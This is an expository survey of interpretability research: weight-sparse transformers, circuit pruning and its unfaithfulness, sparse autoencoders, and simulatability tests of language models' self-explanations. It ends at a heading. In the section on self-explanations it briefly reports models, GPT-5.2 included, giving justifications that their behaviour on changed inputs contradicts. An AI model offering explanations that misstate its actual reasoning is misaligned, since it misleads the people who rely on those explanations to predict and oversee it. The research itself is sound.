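Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Unlike the lasso, this caps the number of non-zero weights directly, but it is a heuristic and may not find the best set of weights to keep. They began with a dense network and tightened the cap gradually, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also applied a milder limit to activations, allowing about 1 in 4 to be non-zero.

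To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. One task is to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on how it opened. Another is to work out whether a variable is a set or a string, because Python uses a different expression to add to each.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could do it. A circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where layers read from or write to the main channels, and its edges are the non-zero weights between them. The researchers gave every node an on-off switch and ran an optimisation that penalised both errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. Switching a node off froze it at its average value over the training data (mean ablation), so that it could no longer carry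 information about the particular input. They accepted a circuit when its loss on the task fell to 0.15, meaning it typically gave the right answer a probability of about 86%.

At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. In the reverse test, freezing only the nodes in a circuit severely reduced performance on the task.

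Among models with the same total number of weights, the sparser ones had smaller circuits, which made them easier to interpret, but they predicted code less well. Widening a model without adding non-zero weights improved both interpretability and prediction, as one would expect if the extra channels let the network separate features that it would otherwise have to mix.

### Reading two circuits

A small circuit could still be unintelligible, so Gao and colleagues examined three small circuits by hand, spending about one working day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so the results may overstate how well the method works.

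The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the code so far is `print('hello`, and the model must choose the closing quotation mark. The circuit works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in an early layer process the opening mark and write to two channels. One channel, the quote detector, is positive for either kind of mark. The other, the quote type classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
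2. At the last token, an attention head (one of several units in an attention layer) decides which earlier token to copy from. It does so by comparing a number at the last token, the query, with a number at each earlier token, the key. The key here is the quote detector, so the head copies mainly from the opening mark. What it copies is the quote type, which is negative in this case, and the model predicts a single mark.

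Every quantity in this chain has a plain description, and a person with a calculator could probably work through it for a short prompt. The circuit therefore comes close to having both of Lipton's properties on this task. The descriptions are less reliable outside this task. When the researchers checked the nodes on all the training data, only some responded to exactly one thing. The circuit also uses only 9 of the 41 edges between its four main components and the rest of the network.

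The second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Python lists can contain other lists, so the right choice depends on how deeply the current list is nested. Three channels activate at every open bracket. An attention head averages their activations over all the tokens so far, which gives a measure of depth. A second head predicts a double bracket if this average exceeds a threshold.

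Anyone who has read the circuit can see that it should fail on long lists, because it counts open brackets by taking an average, which shrinks as the list grows. Suppose the detector is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. For a nested list that began with two open brackets, the average after 10 tokens is 0.2, and the circuit correctly predicts a double bracket. For a flat list of the same length, the average is 0.1, and the circuit correctly predicts a single one. After 40 tokens, the average for the nested list has fallen to 0.05, so the circuit would wrongly close it with one bracket.

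Gao and colleagues tested this on the complete network, and it did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The researchers also made the sparse network close a flat list with two brackets by putting a comment with an unmatched open bracket before the list. These results support the description better than the circuit's size does, because they come from inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

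But the short description leaves out a lot. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and another 59 components that the researchers left out have 1,217 more. They thought this circuit would be hard to trace without already having examples of the task. They described the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, as only partially interpretable.

### What remains unexplained

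Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some nodes are still polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks, where a concept may be spread over several nodes that also do other things. They suggest that some superposition may be useful to a network. Neuronpedia published a tool for browsing the same model, and Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, show a neuron in it that is strongly negative on Python's `sorted` function and strongly positive on the keyword `for`. They label the negative and positive ends of each neuron separately, which makes the neuron readable, but "one neuron, one concept" no longer describes it.

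Some features also carry information in their size, not only in whether they are on or off. In the bracket circuit, for example, the size of the depth channel matters, so a list of the inputs that activate it would not fully explain it. The researchers also say that counting edges does not capture everything people mean by interpretability. The 16-fold result is based on such a count, which is the same kind of measure as the number of terms in a regression. It shows that the circuits are small, but finding that their parts had meanings required reading them.

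Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, raised a more basic doubt about whether the circuits show what the network really does. He trained his own sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, clearly on two tasks and less clearly on a third. He then applied the pruning method to a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence that began with a male name and "when" after one that began with a female name. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right over 95% of the time. The circuit for the sensible version of the task, where the answers were "he" and "she", had about 10 nodes. The network had never learned to do the nonsense task, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that served other purposes.

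In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" in sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged ...". The pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the opposite of the second name's gender works just as well. The full network did not rely on this shortcut, since it was right on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender. But many of the pruned circuits did, and they were almost always wrong on those sentences. Pruning also changed what some nodes meant. One was positive on male names in the full network and negative on female names in the circuit.

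A researcher who works on a rival method suggested a possible cause in a reply to Drori's post. With many nodes to choose from, one can find a set whose removal causes errors that happen to cancel out. Drori also used zero ablation, which sets removed nodes to zero, because it gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation the OpenAI researchers used. He later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, although it gave circuits of about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. He concluded that the pruning method was flawed and that his results had little bearing on whether training with sparse weights is a good idea.

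His results therefore don't refute the string and bracket circuits, which the OpenAI researchers checked by hand. For the bracket circuit, this included testing predictions about the unpruned network. But his results make the 16-fold figure less informative, because a method that can find a small circuit for a nonsense task may also find circuits for real tasks that are too small.

### Asking when a single weight matters

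One way around the problem is to study individual weights instead of circuits, over the whole range of text that the model handles. In *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) look for the inputs on which each non-zero weight matters, meaning that setting it to zero changes the model's predictions. They run the model on a large body of text with and without the weight and collect the places where the predictions differ most. A language model reads these and proposes up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to return "true" wherever the weight matters. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the function checks whether the current word is `import` or `from`.

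They score each function by restoring the weight in some places and not in others. Let $L$ be the model's loss with the weight intact, $L_{\text{off}}$ its loss with the weight at zero everywhere, $L_{\text{true}}$ its loss with the weight restored only where the function is true, and $L_{\text{false}}$ its loss with the weight restored only where the function is false. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{true}} - L}{L_{\text{off}} - L}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{false}} - L}{L_{\text{off}} - L}.$$

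Suppose the loss is 2.0000 with the weight and 2.0010 without it. If restoring the weight where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.0009, the inverse is 0.1. The function is then true in nearly all the places where the weight matters and in few where it doesn't.

A weight counts as interpretable if its best function has a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and is true in no more than half of all places. A function that picked 40% of places at random would fail, with a recovery of about 0.4 and an inverse of about 0.6. But with up to 100 attempts per weight, some functions will pass by luck on the text given to the language model, so the researchers scored the functions again on held-out text. In the strictest version, the robust rate, a weight must also score confidently above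 the level of an uninterpretable one, so that a lucky sample isn't enough.

They compared OpenAI's sparse model, two models that Drori had trained on simple stories (one sparse and one dense), and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on mixed text.

| Model | Passed one held-out check | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 35% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9% | 1.5% |
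| Pythia-70m, dense | 5% | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they share a design and training text. The sparse model has about six times the dense model's share of interpretable weights by the robust rate, but only about twice the share by a single check. The stricter robust test roughly halves the sparse models' figures and removes most of the dense models' passes. Across ten separate samples of text, 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights was stable in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia.

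The conference abstract for the same work gives 17 to 35% for sparse models, which is the range for a single held-out check. Another version of the abstract gives 12 to 31%. Both ends of that range are above the robust rates, so it presumably also comes from a more lenient count. The robust rates are safer to quote because they exclude weights that passed on one favourable sample.

These percentages changed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, although the order of the four networks stayed the same. They may also be too low, because a function that only inspects nearby words can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". One weight connected with closing strings scored −0.98 when functions could check only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also check the previous eight.

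Even a perfect score shows only when a weight matters, which is less than Lipton's definition requires. The function for the `import` weight shows that it has an effect at certain words, but not what it contributes to the prediction there. Around 85% of the non-zero weights in the best network did not pass the robust test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the great majority of the sparse models' weights have an explanation if one includes the zero weights, which are trivially easy to explain. But a weight of zero plays no part in any prediction, so counting it doesn't help a reader understand one.

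Weight-level descriptions can still correct a description of a whole neuron. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". Its individual weights show that it also responds negatively to verbs of thought, such as "believed", and to certain commas and full stops. The label "speech verbs" fairly describes when the neuron is active but only partly explains how its activation is calculated.

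### Limiting activations instead

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse-weight models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists as a challenge.

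Limiting activations is more efficient. Korznikov and colleagues let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active at a time. On the test in which a language model sorts passages by a neuron's description, their network scored 86.6%, compared with 60.5% for a dense network that predicted text equally well. A dense network with as many neurons scored 66.7%, so most of the gain came from sparsity rather than width. For 14 of 15 further sentences, a circuit of at most 50 neurons almost fully reproduced the model's prediction. Across the 35 models they trained, making the layers about 2.3 times wider would make up for the accuracy lost by cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8.

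The gain is real but narrower, because this method is not designed to simplify the weights. Each neuron still takes input from 256 channels, and those connections may be as hard to describe as the ones in any dense network. Under Lipton's definition, limiting activations makes the results of calculations easier to explain, but not the parameters. The models were also tiny and trained only on children's stories, which use a small range of concepts.

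### Finding meaningful parts in a dense network

Since the most capable networks are dense, most research looks for meaningful parts in networks that already exist. The commonest tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It turns a list of activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which most numbers are zero, and then reconstructs the original as

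$$h \approx b + Dz ,$$

where $b$ is a constant and each column of $D$ is the direction for one feature. Applied to the two-channel example, a successful autoencoder would take in two numbers and return three, one each for A, B and C. Related tools called transcoders reproduce what a layer does to its input instead of reconstructing its activations. In effect, both look for a change of coordinates that makes the network's internal states sparse, so the warning from the previous section about short formulas in coordinates that an algorithm has chosen applies here too.

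*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and separates four questions that researchers often treat as one: whether the autoencoder recovers the true features when these are known, whether people can describe the features, whether the network uses them, and whether they are useful for some task. Doing well on one doesn't imply doing well on another. In one cited study, autoencoders trained on networks with random weights had interpretability scores similar to those trained on real networks in several of the settings tested. A high score may therefore be weak evidence about what the network has learned.

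A feature can also be inactive when the concept it appears to represent is present. If an autoencoder has one feature for animals and another for dogs, the dog feature may activate in place of the animal feature on passages about dogs. A reader who relied on the animal feature would wrongly conclude that those passages mentioned no animals. Even when editing a feature changes the output as expected, the result does not prove that the interpretation is correct. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed the model's answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

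Researchers rarely have true features to compare with, but Korznikov and colleagues did, because they knew which neurons their activation-sparse network used. They trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on one of its layers and compared the directions each found with the true ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The autoencoder averaged 0.465 and the transcoder 0.709. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a problem with transcoders that work across several layers at once. In a toy network whose workings are known, such a transcoder could replace a calculation that took several steps with a sum of one-step calculations. The results matched, but the explanation of how the network reached them was wrong.

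It may also be too early to give up on ordinary neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a network's behaviour takes as few neurons as autoencoder features. This leaves open whether each of those neurons has a simple description.

Parameter decomposition takes apart a network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million weights into a sum of simple pieces. Training favours a split in which each input needs only a few pieces. The rest must be removable in any combination without changing the output, including combinations that a search procedure picks to do as much damage as possible. This requirement addresses the kind of failure Drori found, since a circuit that works only because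 errors cancel out would fail when the search removes a different combination. The researchers found that the pieces were mostly easy to describe, and they edited a few by hand to change how the model predicts words for emotions.

Few others have tested the method so far. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to single weight matrices in several language models. It found that the original version did not reproduce the models' behaviour closely enough to include in its comparison of circuits. The paper proposed a rival method, which approximates each matrix as the product of two sparse ones, and testing single matrices is different from testing a whole small model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the success on one 67-million-weight model will carry over.

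Sparse training can also help researchers study an existing network. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with connections that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. This was a preliminary result on two tasks, and the edit for the second task worked less well. In older work that they cite, researchers made only a network's final layer sparse, which leaves fewer terms in the final sum but makes the features entering it no easier to explain.

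### Readable parts in a network that nobody can run

Sparse training encourages meaningful parts. The sparse networks did better than comparable dense ones in tests of both individual neurons and individual weights, and the parts of the two circuits that researchers described most fully had plain meanings. But limits on weights or activations don't require the parts to mean anything to a person, and many don't. Sparsity did more to give parts meaning in neural networks than it did in regression, but someone still has to check each part.

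Meaningful parts also don't make the whole network simulatable. Suppose a sparse network has 10 million non-zero weights, fewer than the number at which Gao and colleagues ran into difficulty. Using every weight once would take 20 million steps. If three quarters of the activations are zero and a person skips the steps that involve them, about 5 million remain. At five seconds a step, predicting a single token would take over nine months of nonstop work.

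By contrast, the string-closing circuit has nine edges, few enough to follow, but it covers only one task. The researchers expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, even if the method works well. They think people may need automated tools to understand those circuits, and they acknowledge that some tasks may have no simple description.

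## What does simulatability mean for a model too large for anyone to run?

If predicting one token with a small sparse network would take a person nine months, nobody will run a commercial language model by hand. Lipton uses "simulatability" for a property of a model, that a person can carry out its steps. Most current work on language models instead uses it for a property of an explanation, that having it makes someone better at predicting what the model will do.

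### From running a model to predicting it

The two senses are nearly the same for a small model. When Slack and colleagues changed one feature slightly and asked for the new answer, participants had the whole model in front of them, so they could predict its output by running it. If the model is too large to show, participants get an explanation instead, such as a list of the words that most influenced the output or a paragraph the model generates to justify its answer. They can then only infer what the model will do, and they may be wrong even if they read the explanation carefully.

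Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, trace this usage partly to an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, which defined simulatability as a user's ability to predict a model's behaviour from its explanation. The usage covers two tasks. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for a changed input. For example, she might learn that a model refused a loan because the applicant's income was too low, and then predict whether it would still refuse if the applicant earned 5,000 more. Changing the input matters because an explanation of a particular decision often reveals that decision.

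In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended testing explanations by having people use them to predict a model's outputs. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal did this in 2020, asking people to predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used counterfactual simulation to test the explanations that language models give of their own answers, and found that the models often did not behave on changed inputs as their explanations suggested.

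### Why the baseline matters

The usual score for an explanation is prediction accuracy with it minus prediction accuracy without it. Suppose one bank's model approves 90% of applicants. A participant who knows this and always answers "approved" is right 90% of the time, and an explanation raises her accuracy to 92%. Another bank's model approves half of its applicants, and an explanation raises accuracy from 50% to 75%. The second explanation scores 25 points and the first only 2, even though accuracy with the first explanation is much higher.

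A high baseline also leaves little room for improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}} .$$

Here $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the two accuracies. The normalised gain is 2/10, or 20%, for the first bank's explanation and 25/50, or 50%, for the second's. The correction makes the score unstable when the baseline is very high. At a baseline of 98%, a one-point improvement in accuracy, which could easily be noise, gives a normalised gain of 50%.

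### Do language models' explanations of themselves help?

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned records from seven data sets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five other language models, the predictors, then guessed how the tested model would answer a question about a second record.

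The choice of second record matters because the explanation may not cover it. In an example from Chen, Zhong and colleagues, a model compares weights to conclude that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting the answer requires knowing what weight the model would give a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using real records that differed from the first in at most two features.

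Across 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations from each of the 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The gain varied by subject, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit.

For about 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men.

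An explanation might help only because it reminds the predictor which facts usually matter, such as the type of chest pain in heart disease. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. Mayne and colleagues read this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the difference is small. In the GPT-5 family, normalised gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could supply without access to the one being explained.

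All the predictors in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to general-knowledge questions, first without its explanations and then with them. The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct answers in 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One volunteer read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred how it would judge police officers.

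Language models in the same study seemed to benefit far more from explanations, which raised accuracy by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 points for the stronger GPT-4.1. But the people had to answer yes or no even if they had no idea, while the language models could decline to guess, and the researchers counted a refusal as an error.

In one typical condition, GPT-3.5 guessed 57% of the time without the explanation and 91% of the time with it, while the accuracy of its guesses rose only from 84% to 88%. Its overall accuracy rose 33 points, from 48% to 81%, and 29 of those points would have appeared even if its guesses had become no more accurate. The explanations mostly led GPT-3.5 to answer more often, so its gain is a poor estimate of how much they would help a person.

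### Which kinds of explanation help most?

In a later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared two families of explanation, feature attributions and self-generated rationales. Feature attributions score how much each part of the input influenced the output, and the researchers turned these scores into statements such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". Self-generated rationales are reasons the model writes itself, either step by step before it answers or as a justification afterwards.

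Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions. The table gives the change in the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer, as a range from the lowest of the three models to the highest.

| Explanation | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
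| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence, with its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attributions that a language model rewrote as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A few words out of context were useless, and rewriting the attributions in more fluent language didn't make them informative. The gap between sentences and words also shows that the score depends on both the method that found the influential parts and how the explanation is presented.

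The large gain from step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret. Reasoning from one model, Llama, raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points, but it also raised the accuracy of predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. So about three quarters of the gain came from information about the passage or the task rather than about Llama.

Some of the reasoning may also have given away the answer to the follow-up question. In one example, the follow-up asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The reasoning, which was supposed to be about the first question, included the fact that the passage didn't mention the eastern office, and GPT-5-mini correctly changed its prediction from a date to "no answer". If this happened often, the score partly measures how much of the second answer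 was already in the reasoning.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

Language models now often replace people in simulatability tests because studies with people are slow and expensive. Poché and colleagues found that a language model in this role can score well without using the explanation.

The researchers worked with classifiers, which sort texts into categories, such as biographies by occupation or film reviews by whether they are positive. A simulator had to predict the labels a classifier would give to 20 texts. Depending on the prompt, it was given only the category names, or also 20 other texts with the classifier's labels, or explanations as well. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier got half of them wrong. A simulator that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%.

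Given only the category names, simulators scored above 70% on several data sets. A simulator that matches all of the classifier's correct labels must still match at least 40% of its errors to reach 70%. The simulators had no information about the classifier, so they were probably making the same mistakes as it did on ambiguous texts. On film reviews, the simulators gave the correct label nearly every time and so agreed with the classifier only about half the time. They were judging the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's labels.

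Explanations changed the simulators' scores little. For three of the four simulators, the most useful kind generally added one to three points, while the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly did worse with explanations. The content of the explanations also seemed to matter little. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another gave only "Professor", "Faculty" and similar words, as evidence against the label. The simulators averaged 71.2% with either. Telling a simulator to reproduce the classifier's label even when the simulator disagreed with it generally lowered the score.

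In 2025, Poché and other colleagues published an earlier method, ConSim, that hides the category names to block this shortcut. The simulator sees only labels like "Class_0" and has to infer their meaning from the examples and explanations. The new study shows that this creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues invented a dummy explanation that only names the category, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. It outscored every real method, even though it contains no information about how the classifier decides.

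The new study broadly reproduced ConSim's ranking of explanation methods, but the methods differed clearly only when the category names were hidden, and in that setting a method can win by revealing the names. When the names were visible, most of the score came from what the simulator already knew. Accuracy scores reported without a baseline, including earlier ones, are therefore very weak evidence about the explanations. A small gain is also ambiguous, because the explanation may have contained nothing useful or the simulator may not have used it.

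Poché and colleagues allow that simulators may sometimes use explanations. They tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters, without extended reasoning, and stronger ones may behave differently. They recommend using several simulators, including more cases that the classifier gets wrong, choosing tasks that a simulator can't already solve, and adding a dummy explanation that leaks the labels as a control. Mayne and colleagues used swapped explanations as a similar control, and these accounted for most of the gain in their study.

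### Scoring a description of a neuron

Researchers now also use simulation to test decomposability, which has lacked an agreed test. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes its three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads five excerpts of 64 tokens on which a neuron is most active, together with the neuron's activity on each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a description.
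2. GPT-4 receives only the description and some other text, and predicts the neuron's activity on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

Suppose a neuron's activity on the six tokens "The ship left in May." is 0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, counting the full stop as a token. A simulator given the description "names of months" might predict 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 0. The correlation between the predicted and actual activity is 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Given the vaguer description "words about travel or time", the simulator might predict 0, 10, 0, 0, 10, 0, and the correlation drops to 0.63.

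One advantage of this method is that a description can fail the test, since it has to work on text its author didn't see. The test also needs no human judges, so researchers can apply it to the millions of features that a sparse autoencoder may find in a large model.

The scores are often low. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that GPT-4 averaged 0.160 on 400 neurons from the data that OpenAI released with the 2023 paper, a correlation that accounts for less than 3% of the variation in a neuron's activity. A newer commercial model, tested on 49 autoencoder features, averaged 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between features. The simulator was clearly using the descriptions, but even 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation.

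Chen also found shortcuts in the scoring data. Bills and colleagues tested each neuron on a mixture of passages that activate it strongly and random ones, and their files list the five strongest passages first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five passages and none elsewhere scores 0.227, more than GPT-4. GPT-4 didn't see the order, so it can't have used this rule, but the rule shows that a score of 0.160 doesn't require knowing which tokens activate the neuron.

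A related test, called fuzzing, marks some tokens in a passage and asks a language model whether the marked tokens fit the description. On the website Neuronpedia, passages that activate a feature are usually 17 tokens long, with the strongest token in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive passages, while language models that read the descriptions averaged 83.8%.

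Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the code. If the marks on inactive passages were in random places instead, the rule would score 88.0%, which is not clearly better than the language models. A rule that only counts the marks scored 96.9%, and that score doesn't depend on where the marks were.

Chen did not find that these shortcuts changed which features scored highest, but the only direct test covered 49 features and one simulator. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to decisions about how to set up the scoring. Autoencoders trained on random networks can also score well, as noted earlier, so a single score is hard to interpret without controls. Shuffling the descriptions is a good control because a simulator that isn't using them will score just as well with shuffled ones.

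### What a correct prediction leaves out

Even a perfect score would show only when a neuron is active. Unlike the earlier test of single weights, it would not show where the neuron affects the predictions. Suppose a neuron is active on the names of cities. "City names" would be a perfect description whether the neuron makes the network more likely to mention a country next, makes it less likely to produce a verb, or has no effect because later layers don't use its output. Chen cites a 2023 study which found that a description can score highly and still miss what a neuron does in the network.

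*Circuit Insights* (2025) makes a similar criticism and describes other tests, which check whether a description captures a feature's effect on the output. A simulation score also doesn't cover the weights and calculations that produce a neuron's activity.

The score also doesn't measure whether any person understands the neuron. If one language model writes the description and another uses it, the description can pass the test without anyone reading it. People may not get the same benefit from the description, and the volunteers who read GPT-4's explanations did not.

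Predicting a whole model's outputs has a similar weakness. Suppose a bank's model refuses loans based on the applicant's postcode, but its explanations cite low income. If low income and a refused postcode go together for nine applicants in ten, someone who believes the explanations will predict about 90% of the decisions correctly. Only applicants with a low income and a favoured postcode, or the reverse, would reveal the error. Real records contain few such applicants, which is a drawback of drawing the changed inputs from real data, as Mayne and colleagues did. Artificial records could separate the two features, but they might not resemble the real applications the model will be used on.

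The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues analyzed shows the difference in a real network. Someone told only that the network counts open brackets would correctly predict its output on short lists, and the explanation would score highly. But they would be wrong about long lists, where only the researchers who had read the circuit expected the network to fail.

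## Do people judge a model better when they can run it or read its parts?

Someone who can predict a model's output still has to decide whether to act on it. In the study by Slack and colleagues, participants passed if they ran the model correctly, even when its answer wasn't sensible. Doctors, loan officers and judges, by contrast, usually see the prediction and need to know when to follow it. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), in experiments on this task, people see the output and explanation together, and researchers measure how much they rely on the output or how well the person and the model perform together.

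### When trust is well placed

Lipton asked whether trusting a model means more than being confident that it is accurate. If it doesn't, he argued, a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and interpretability serves no purpose. But he thought people might also care about which cases the model gets right. Suppose a doctor and a model each diagnose 90 out of 100 patients correctly. If they are wrong about the same 10 patients, letting the model decide causes no extra errors. If no patient is misdiagnosed by both, a doctor who always knew when to overrule the model could diagnose all 100 correctly.

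Trust is well placed if a person follows the model's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call this appropriate reliance. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude, and the two don't always match. A person may trust a model because it tends to agree with her, or distrust a model that she has to use anyway.

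The number of correct decisions doesn't show whether someone relies on a model appropriately. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 loan applications, and each decision is a yes or a no. An officer who always follows the model gets 80 right and accepts all 20 of its errors. A colleague who overrules ten of its errors and ten of its correct predictions also gets 80 right. If she overruled the same ten errors but only two correct predictions, she would get 88 right. Overruling the model improves her results only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrules.

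Agreement with the model can mislead too, because a person may already have held the same opinion. Most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore ask for a decision before the advice and another after it. Researchers can then count how often people switched when their first decision was wrong and the advice was right, and how often they kept a correct first decision when the advice was wrong.

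### Four experiments on apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether simple, visible models help people rely on predictions appropriately. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, registering their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear regression.

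The researchers varied only how they presented the model. It had either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The visible two-feature model was

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000 .$$

For an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, this gives 840,000 dollars. The apartment sold for 849,000. The eight-feature model also used facts such as the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Every participant saw all eight facts about each apartment, even if the model used only two. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same prediction after rounding to the nearest 100,000 dollars, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

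The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About a fifth got no model. After ten practice apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each, those with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the real price.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model best predicted its output, as the researchers had expected. But on the ten ordinary apartments, their own estimates were no closer to their model's predictions than those of people who used the eight-feature model with its weights hidden (p = 0.5). Following the model more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate on average than they were. They rated their confidence in the model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale, but the second experiment found no significant difference in confidence.

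People who saw the eight-feature model's weights predicted its output worse than any other group, including people who saw no weights. Working out one prediction takes 16 steps, or 80 seconds at five seconds a step, so the model is simulatable in Lipton's practical sense. But participants evidently didn't do the arithmetic reliably. This group's own price estimates were also less accurate than those of the other groups with a model, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

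### The apartment with three bathrooms

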